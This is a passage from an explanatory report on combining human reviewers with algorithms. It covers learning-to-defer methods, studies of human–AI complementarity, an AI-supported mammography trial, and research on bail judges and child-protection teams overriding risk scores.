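With *u* at 80%, the gain disappears once *v* reaches 50%. If the office chose her 240 claims at random, it would get 89.8% right overall, less than the system gets alone. The gain therefore comes entirely from choosing the right quarter of the claims to give her.

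Routing by type also falls well short of what the person and the system could achieve together. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right on 98.2% of the claims. To get close to that figure, the office would have to know which of them was right about each claim, and that is usually as hard as deciding the claim.

### How a system learns to defer

Under a deferral rule, the system decides some cases and passes the others to a person. The simplest rule sends the person any case in which the system's confidence is low, but the person may find that case even harder. Learning-to-defer methods also take the person's accuracy into account. Madras and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag worked out a sound way to train such a system in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

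Let *x* be the claim, *y* the right answer, *h*(*x*) the system's answer and *m* the caseworker's. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it decides. The combined loss is the expected error rate of the two together:

L = E[(1 − *r*(*x*)) × 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*) + *r*(*x*) × 1(*m* ≠ *y*)].

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. One of the two terms is always zero, so only the party that decides the claim can add an error. The loss is lowest if the system gives the likeliest answer when it decides, and defers whenever

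P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ the system's probability of being right about *x*.

The system defers to the caseworker when she is at least as likely as it is to be right about a particular claim. It should decide the claim itself at 60% confidence if she gets only 55% of such claims right, but defer at 90% confidence if she gets 95% right.

A computer cannot easily minimise this loss directly, because a small change to the model usually changes no decision and so gives no hint of which way to adjust it. Developers use a smoother substitute:

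1. They collect past claims for which they know both the right answer and the caseworker's answer.
2. They add a third option, "defer", to "pay" and "refuse".
3. On each past claim, training raises the score of the right answer. It also raises the score of "defer" if the caseworker was right.
4. On a new claim, the system takes the option with the highest score.

With enough data, the three scores become proportional to the chances that "pay" is right, that "refuse" is right and that the caseworker is right. For an unusual claim, these chances might be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. Scaled to add up to 100%, the scores are 33%, 22% and 44%, so the system defers to the caseworker. For a routine claim with chances of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.9, the scores are 52%, 1% and 47%, so the system pays.

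The first step is the hardest for a benefits office, which would have to give caseworkers a sample of all kinds of claims, including ones it would never normally send them, and investigate every claim in the sample. The basic loss also treats all errors as equally bad and ignores the caseworker's time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) adds a penalty for each consultation, in some experiments a tenth of the penalty for an error. If the penalty for consulting the caseworker were a quarter of the penalty for an error, sending her unusual claims would no longer be worthwhile, since each consultation prevents only a fifth of an error on average.

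### When reviewers tire or change

The standard method assumes that a person's accuracy stays constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. They also found nine people in an image-labelling project who passed its attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of their sessions to the second.

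Such a decline can undo the benefit of deferral. Suppose that by late afternoon the caseworker is right about 80% of routine claims and 55% of unusual ones. If the router keeps sending her the same share of each, overall accuracy falls from 93.0% to 88.2%, below the 90.4% that the system would achieve alone. The system should now decide all the claims itself, but it cannot detect that she is tired.

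Mou and colleagues therefore give the deferral rule a running record of whether the person's recent decisions were right. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, this was more accurate than the standard method, though the experts were simulated, some of them based on real people's declining accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts fatigue from how much work the person has already done. In a benefits office, it may take weeks to discover whether a decision was right, so a record of past decisions may not show how tired the caseworker is now. A limit on the number of difficult claims per day would be cruder but easier to run.

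Deferral can also change the mix of claims she handles. Two-thirds of the claims she now receives are unusual, compared with a fifth before, so her old accuracy figures may no longer apply. If someone replaces her, the system will keep deferring based on her strengths until the office has collected enough of the new person's decisions.

### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. A *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower.

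| Combination compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| The better party, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better party, in creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better party, when people were stronger | +0.46 |
| The better party, when AI was stronger | −0.54 |

On average in the experiments, a person and a system together did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Results were better for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, than for choosing between fixed options. The average gain on creation tasks came from only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

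The bottom two rows matter more for oversight. In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people are better at judging when to trust the AI if they are better than it at the task, as with the birds, than if they are worse, as with the hotel reviews. In the example of 1,000 claims, the system is slightly stronger overall, so the office should probably expect a loss if the caseworker made the final decision on every claim, even though a good division of the same claims would produce a gain.

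The experiments varied widely, so the averages do not predict what will happen in any one office. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall loss or gain. A re-analysis, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned how their decisions had turned out. Only three of the experiments tested a fixed division of work. Their four results averaged +0.22, but that is too few results to rule out chance.

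The loss persists with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. By October 2026 they had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only weak support for dividing the work, since those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the agents' work.

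### Control can raise uptake and lower accuracy

Organisations sometimes give people the final say because those people would otherwise refuse to use the system. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich, and report the results in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and knew that the two sources were equally accurate. The researchers had selected human estimates that almost matched the model's, so that only the label differed.

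When students had to accept the model's estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the estimate raised that share by seven percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They also adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by less, than those with small errors, even though a final say is supposed to be most useful when the system is badly wrong.

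The students probably had little information that the model lacked because, unlike caseworkers, they could not interview the people in the profiles or ask for documents. The experiment is still evidence against giving people control merely to make a system acceptable. If staff would otherwise ignore an accurate system, some loss of accuracy from their adjustments may be worth accepting, but the office should measure that loss.

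### The Swedish mammography trial

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a Swedish trial that divided the work of breast cancer screening between radiologists and an AI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a procedure in which an AI's risk score determined the number of readers. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were to display only after reading the images without them. A radiologist always made the final decision to recall a woman for more tests.

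*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson et al., 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström et al., 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
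|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Sensitivity here is the share of cancers that screening found, known as the hit rate in signal detection theory. Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers than screening without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765). Only 7.2% of the examinations in the AI group had a score of 10 and so went to two readers.

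The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a rate from 35% lower to 18% higher. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that the new procedure was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards (about 82 with AI and 93 without). Many of the other additional cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Some might never have made anyone ill. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade early cancers that cause most concern about unnecessary treatment, but Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not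 measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

The trial did not establish complementarity either, because no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. But there is some evidence that the radiologists contributed. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI marked 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 could have increased false alarms in the AI group by about half.

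The researchers showed radiologists the risk score to bias them deliberately. They expected the radiologists to become less suspicious of low-risk examinations and more suspicious of high-risk ones, as a reviewer with two thresholds should. This approach depends on a score calibrated for the cases being read. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gave radiologists 758 examinations, half of them with cancer, and an AI calibrated for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With the AI, false alarms fell sharply, but the share of cancers found also fell from 81% to 75%.

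The Swedish result also comes from one reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI product and one make of mammography machine. A benefits office could give risky cases a second reader too, but it would find it harder to copy the follow-up, in which researchers used biopsies and a cancer registry to check which readings were right.

### The case for leaving the person out

If the system is more accurate than the person on every kind of case that anyone can identify, the best deferral rule sends no cases to the person. Suppose the office's next system gets 85% of unusual claims right. It would then get 95.4% of all claims right, and sending any of the unusual ones to a caseworker who gets 80% of them right would lower that figure. Vaccaro similarly says in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) that it is sometimes best to leave some tasks only to people and others only to AI.

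Some of the strongest evidence for this view comes from medicine. Sánchez reviews a trial of GPT-4, an older language model, in which doctors working through written cases scored 74% without the model and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. Another system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. It detected 87% of cases and correctly cleared 91% of people without the disease. A 2023 Stockholm study found that AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists in breast screening. Its senior author, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that AI could now replace some radiologists' readings.

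The Swedish trial's figures also suggest that more of the reading could be automated. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, or about one in every 5,000. If the AI had cleared these examinations alone, it would have eliminated about two-thirds of the readings that radiologists still did in the AI group, but it could have missed up to six of the 244 cancers found. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on what the radiologists would do with the time saved.

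One reply is that average accuracy doesn't measure how serious the errors are or who suffers them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that including a person may be worthwhile, even if accuracy falls somewhat, when that person prevents rare but very harmful mistakes. In the original example, the system alone makes 96 errors, and 80 of them affect the 200 people with unusual claims. An office that cared only about the total could consider this a success even though two in five of those people had their claims decided wrongly.

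Defenders of human involvement can also question the comparison. Written medical cases already contain the relevant facts, which a real doctor has to find by questioning and examining the patient. A system may also do worse in a new setting than its developers' tests suggest. Sánchez cites a hospital model for detecting sepsis that scored only 0.63 in an independent test, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. People who stop practising may also become unable to take over from a system. In one study Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using it routinely and in 22.4% afterwards, though a before-and-after comparison cannot prove that AI caused the drop.

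These replies are strongest for unusual cases and serious, irreversible errors. They give little reason to have a caseworker approve 800 routine claims on which the system makes a fifth as many mistakes as she does. The office would still owe those claimants the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions, and would need to check that the system was still 98% accurate. A random sample of 100 routine claims should contain about two errors, or four if the error rate had doubled, but chance alone could easily produce that difference. The office would have to pool several samples to tell whether the system had become worse.

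## Overrides in courts and child protection

Nobody can check a bail judge's decisions as completely as the Swedish researchers could check radiologists' readings, which they compared with biopsies and a cancer registry. After an arrest, the judge decides whether the defendant goes home until the trial or waits in jail. If a defendant who goes home misses a court date or commits another crime, the court will often find out, but it never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

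In the selective labels problem, the decision itself determines which outcomes anyone sees. Lenders face it too, because they never see whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. The problem makes overrides especially hard to assess. If software recommends release and the judge orders detention, no later event can show that the judge was wrong.

### Scoring decisions whose outcomes nobody sees

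Suppose a judge handles 1,000 defendants and releases 800, of whom 120 (15%) commit misconduct. An algorithm would also have released 800, including 700 of the same people, 98 of whom commit misconduct. The judge jailed the other 100. If none of those 100 would have committed misconduct, the algorithm's misconduct rate would be 98/800, or about 12%. If all of them would have, it would be 198/800, or about 25%. The judge's 15% falls between the two, so her record doesn't show whether her overrides helped.

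The 100 may have been more dangerous than their scores suggest, because the judge may have jailed them for something missing from the data, such as a threat to a witness. The comparison is meant to find out whether judges know such things, so researchers cannot assume that the 100 would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores.

A second judge can supply the missing information if the court assigns cases at random. Suppose she handles another 1,000 defendants from the same court, who should be about as risky as the first group. She is more lenient, and releases 790 of the 800 whom the algorithm would release. Of these 790, 104 commit misconduct. Whatever the remaining ten would have done, the algorithm's misconduct rate must lie between 104/800 and 114/800, or roughly 13% to 14%. The first judge released as many people as the algorithm would have, but had a rate of 15%,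 so the first judge's overrides increased misconduct.

The comparison has to keep the number of releases the same. A judge who releases only the few defendants she considers safest will see little misconduct because her threshold is strict, not because she is good at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

### Sixty-two bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied this approach to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges worked on a rota, so defendants who came in at similar times were assigned to judges nearly at random.

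The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, and turns the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. About 16% of defendants scored 6 for the risk of a new arrest, which produces a recommendation to detain. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

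No judge released everyone, so the researchers plotted defendants' misconduct rates against judges' release rates and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that the misconduct rate would be 14.7% if all defendants were released. They then repeated this for defendants below each of a series of scores to estimate the misconduct rate the algorithm would have achieved at each judge's release rate.

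They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 offences a year. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so on their cases the judge and the algorithm showed complementarity, at least compared with the algorithm alone.

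Released defendants had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% expected if judges had released defendants at random. If both figures are right, the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9% if released. This estimate is fragile because the 14.7% has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would move the 9% by about six points.

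The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for every possibility beyond that. Without the near-random assignment, they could have said only that the share was between 0% and 98%.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. This suggests that the results do not arise just because judges care more about violence than about missed court dates. Judges may also have had goals other than reducing misconduct, but the law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct.

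### What set the better judges apart

The better judges and the other judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges also had similar experience, politics and demographic backgrounds. The one clear difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

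The judges' results seem to have depended on how they used information that the algorithm left out. The report they received also gave the defendant's address and a description of the charges, and sometimes included a warning from a pretrial officer, for example about a threat to a victim. The researchers built a model that predicted judges' release decisions from only the facts the algorithm used. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that the additional information helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, so for them the information was probably mostly noise.

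Some of the noise in the weaker judges' decisions came from giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to officers' warnings, which predict more. After a released defendant was arrested for serious violence, these judges also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey about when they set money bail, they gave much more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, which raises the possibility of selective adherence. The better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

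A court could not easily reserve overrides for its best judges. Even with about 610 cases per judge on average, Angelova and colleagues found the individual estimates too imprecise to say reliably how good each judge was. They counted judges as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% probability that they were worse than the algorithm, so some judges in that group are probably worse too. Skill did persist, however, as judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance. Training judges to ignore the misleading facts may be more practical than ranking judges by skill, though the study did not test whether they can learn to do so.

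### A randomised trial in Dane County

Another way to get around the problem of selective labels is to show the score in some cases and hide it in others. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed such a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each of 1,891 first arrests, a judge decided whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature alone. The trial randomised whether the judge saw a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history.

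Nobody knows which of the people who had to post bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. The trial can still show whether the score changed the number of such mistakes. Here are invented figures for 1,000 people in each group:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, no new crime | 600 | 615 |
| Released on a signature, new crime | 150 | 155 |
| Cash bail, future conduct unknown | 250 | 230 |

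Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of people who would commit no crime if released on a signature. If 15 more of those people get a signature release in the group whose judges see the score, then 15 fewer face unnecessary bail. The score has therefore prevented 15 unnecessary bails and allowed five more crimes, although the total number of unnecessary bails in each group is still unknown. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so judges must not tell defendants whether they saw the score.

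In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation about six percentage points more often when it was shown, but the share of wrong decisions did not change detectably. The researchers estimated that providing the score only for the people with the most risk factors would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

A judge had to make every decision in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how the score alone would have done. Even so, following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail for more people than the judge's decisions did. The judge was clearly preferable if one considers an unnecessary bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone released on a signature. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. Llama 3, a language model that the researchers gave the same facts, was also harsher than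 the judge.

This result and the finding about the 62 judges seem to conflict because the two studies compared different things. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match each judge's, while the Dane County analysis used the actual recommendations, which had a stricter threshold. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still lead to more unnecessary bail if its designers set the threshold too low. The Dane County results also come from interim data, about 40% of the trial's cases, and from one judge, who may have been unusually good.

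### Recommendations and blame

If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge may read about it in the newspaper. But nobody can tell when a judge has jailed someone who would have committed no crime if released. Selective labels therefore affect what judges want to do as well as what researchers can measure.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studies how an algorithm can change this incentive. In her model, a judge sets money bail if

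P(misconduct if released) × cost of the blame > P(detention if bail is set) × cost of detaining someone.

Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct, and money bail has a 40% chance of keeping the defendant in jail. The judge gives the blame for misconduct a weight of 10 and detaining someone a weight of 2. The expected blame from release is 1 (0.1 × 10), which exceeds the expected burden of detention under money bail, 0.8 (0.4 × 2), so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the state recommends release. The judge can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong, so the weight of the blame falls to 7. The expected blame falls to 0.7, and the judge releases the defendant, although her estimate of the risk has not changed.

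A June 2011 law in Kentucky made it possible to test whether recommendations influence judges only by informing them about risk. Judges there could already hear whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The law added a recommendation to release everyone at low or moderate risk without money bail, but the calculation of risk stayed the same. If recommendations had no other effect, judges who already knew the risk level should have decided as before.

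Albright used about 131,000 cases and compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Release without money bail rose by about 50% relative to its earlier level. Part of that rise could have come from another provision of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level. She estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, although judges can hardly have learned anything new from their low scores.

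The results fit the theory about blame, though some judges may instead have thought they should do what the legislature asked. Either way, whoever sets the threshold has a great deal of influence. The Kentucky recommendation covered 90% of defendants when judges were releasing only 32% without money bail. The state recommended release for scores below 14, but would have had to set the threshold at 4 to match existing practice.

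Albright also suggests that when the weaker judges detain more people after a released defendant commits a violent crime, they may be protecting themselves from closer public scrutiny rather than misjudging risk. If so, better predictions would do little to change their behavior.

### Child-protection teams in Colorado

Child-protection agencies in the United States cannot visit every family reported for abuse or neglect. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) studied a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. They read the allegation aloud, looked up the family's history and had to agree on whether to send an investigator. They sent one for about 30% of reports.

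The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. It relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the allegation the team had just heard. The workers themselves could have looked up nearly all of the information it used.

For 17 months, the trial, which included 4,681 children, randomized by family whether teams could see the score. Teams consulted it in at least 73% of the cases where they could, and remained free to ignore it. The researchers measured outcomes using statewide hospital records. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not a social worker has visited, so the researchers could still measure the outcome when a team decided against an investigation.

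Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions with injuries, about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 15. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just statistically significant. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The score failed to appear in 11% of the cases where teams should have seen it, and those children did no better than the comparison group. This makes it less likely that something else about the treated families explains the result.

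### What the teams did with the score

The teams sent more investigators to children who later went to hospital with signs of harm, and fewer to children in better health. They did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring ones. Their discussion notes show that when the score was available, they talked more about facts it did not contain, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report, which may explain the shift. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could focus more on the present allegation. The gains were largest in complicated cases.

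A high score alone is also a poor reason for another visit. In the trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year. Suppose one child scores 19, but an investigator saw the family two months ago, and a new visit would reduce the child's risk of injury from 10% to 9%. Another child scores 6, but a teacher has reported a bruise and a new adult in the home, and a visit would reduce the risk from 6% to 3%, preventing three times as much harm as the first visit.

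Seeing the score may also have reduced unequal treatment. Among children with below-median scores, teams that couldn't see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and this gap almost disappeared among teams that could. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Gaps in hospital harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to narrow, but this could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result for these gaps, but the researchers traced it to a fault in how their software ran the test.

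The researchers estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. That would make the trial a rare field example of complementarity, but they had to reconstruct the score-only results statistically, because the law did not permit a group in which the algorithm decided.

### Northampton County

In a second trial, supervisors followed the score more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised access to a risk score for 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score alongside the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but changed little for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

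Both trials indicate that professionals can use a score well when they keep the final say, but the trials measured success differently. In Colorado, injuries fell but the number of later reports did not detectably change. Grimon and Mills consider such reports a noisy measure because they depend on who happens to be in contact with a family. Foster care could also reduce later reports partly because the child no longer lives with the people teachers or neighbours would have reported. The Northampton result would be more convincing if hospital records showed the same improvement.

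### The glitch in Allegheny County

In 2016, Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, became one of the first places to use a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a stronger push to follow the score than in Colorado. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, though supervisors can override that default.

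A technical fault there caused the software to show call workers miscalculated scores for some reports. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that workers' decisions generally moved closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but that workers were less likely to follow a score when the fault had distorted it. Racial and socioeconomic gaps were also substantially smaller than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

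The glitch accidentally tested workers in the way that deliberately planted errors would. Workers treated distorted and correct scores differently, which is much better evidence that they were checking the scores than an agreement rate would be. They presumably noticed that some scores did not fit what the caller had told them or what they found in the records. But the finding does not establish that resisting wrong scores made children safer. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports mixed results on safety. Workers investigated more children who needed help, but children whose cases they did not investigate were no less likely to be reported again.

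### Why the results differ

The studies do not all ask whether overrides help:

| Setting | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | Judges with the algorithm against the algorithm alone | 90% of judges did worse |
| Dane County bail judge | Judge with the score against judge alone | No detectable difference |
| Dane County bail judge | Score alone against judge | Score imposed more unnecessary bail |
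| Colorado teams | Teams with the score against teams alone | Less hospital harm |
| Northampton supervisors | Supervisors with the score against supervisors alone | Fewer later reports |

The child-protection trials show that a score improved human decisions, while the study of 62 judges shows that most of them made worse decisions than the algorithm. An algorithm can help people who still decide worse than it does, since they might do even worse without it. Only the Colorado estimate and the glitch provide much evidence on whether social workers improve on a score.

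Still, some of the difference is probably real, most likely because the Colorado teams had more useful information beyond the score than the mid-Atlantic judges did. The judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and in which they usually asked no questions. Much of what they knew beyond the score was of little use. The Colorado teams had heard the allegation itself, which the algorithm had not used and which is often the most important fact about the case.

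The aims also differ. Bail judges have to minimise misconduct, which is exactly what their algorithm predicts. Jail prevents almost all misconduct, so detaining the riskiest defendants prevents the most. The Colorado algorithm predicts removal to foster care, which is only a proxy for harm, and an investigation helps some children much more than others. Child protection workers therefore have more legitimate reasons to depart from a score than judges do. Allegheny County stopped using new reports as a proxy because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, according to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

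Fear of blame affects social workers as well as judges, since a social worker who leaves a child in danger may also end up in the news. But a judge can respond by jailing more people, whereas an agency with a fixed number of investigators has to choose which families to visit. That limit may have helped in Colorado by making the teams consider which families most needed a visit.

Teamwork could also affect how people use a score, because a colleague may question a weak reason for ignoring it and responsibility does not fall on one person. The evidence for this is thin. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied another large county in the western United States, where teams decided together. Because of a technical limit, morning teams could see a risk score but afternoon teams could not. Across about 130,000 observations, the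 score led teams to investigate somewhat fewer low-risk reports, had no effect on higher-risk ones, and lost influence over time. Teamwork evidently does not guarantee that people will make much use of a score.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that workers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This may be sensible, since a middling score adds little to what they would have assumed anyway. It also means the average effect of a score can be small even if workers use extreme scores well.

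A benefits office could use both research designs by assigning flagged claims to its caseworkers at random and hiding the score in a random half of them. The office can also investigate a sample of the claims its caseworkers refused and find out how many were eligible, whereas a court can never find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

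## Feedback loops between reviewers, outcomes and models

Once a benefits office has investigated a sample of refused claims, it knows which refusals were wrong. It can tell the caseworkers who made them, or correct the records and retrain the model. If it does neither, the wrong refusals may enter the next model's training data as examples of good decisions. A feedback loop is a path by which the results of decisions or corrections return to change later decisions, reviewers or models. Three of them matter for oversight:

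- Outcome feedback: reviewers learn how their decisions turned out and adjust how they decide.
- Retraining on corrections: developers use reviewers' overrides as examples for the next version of the model.
- Self-selected data: decisions determine which cases anyone investigates, and therefore which cases the next model learns from.

An office has to set up outcome feedback and retraining deliberately. Its past decisions will select its data whether or not anyone intends it.

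### Outcome feedback in earlier experiments

A meta-analysis of 74 studies found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger and colleagues re-examined these studies and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, and only ten of the 74 gave participants the right answers as they went along.

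| | Results | Average *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A positive *g* means the person and the AI together beat the better of the two alone. Only the loss for results with explanations but no feedback is clearly different from zero. The gap between results with and without feedback was 0.34, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The gap was larger among results with explanations, at 0.60 (0 to 0.94), and feedback made no detectable difference among results without explanations.

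A plausible reason for this pattern is that feedback lets caseworkers check the software's explanations. If the software repeatedly gives high income as the reason for its decisions, and the income repeatedly turns out to look high only because a payslip was counted twice, a caseworker can learn to distrust that particular explanation.

The evidence is correlational, however, because none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether participants got feedback. Researchers who gave feedback may have chosen tasks that suit people better, and people who outperform the AI tend to gain from the combination with or without feedback. The direction of the results stayed the same when Berger and colleagues added the other recorded study characteristics to their analysis one at a time, but this cannot account for differences nobody recorded. The earlier experiment with beer and book reviews is one of the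 ten studies, so feedback evidently did not stop explanations from leading people to accept wrong answers.

### Experiments that vary feedback

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, did randomise feedback. In two experiments, 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They gave a first estimate, saw the estimate of an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and then gave a final one. Some participants then learned what the couple had decided. The researchers also varied whether the AI's estimate came with an explanation, and measured how far people moved towards the AI:

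weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

Suppose someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 80%. A final estimate of 60% gives a weight of 0.5, and 80% gives 1. Overshooting the AI to 90% gives 1.25, and moving away from it to 30% gives −0.25.

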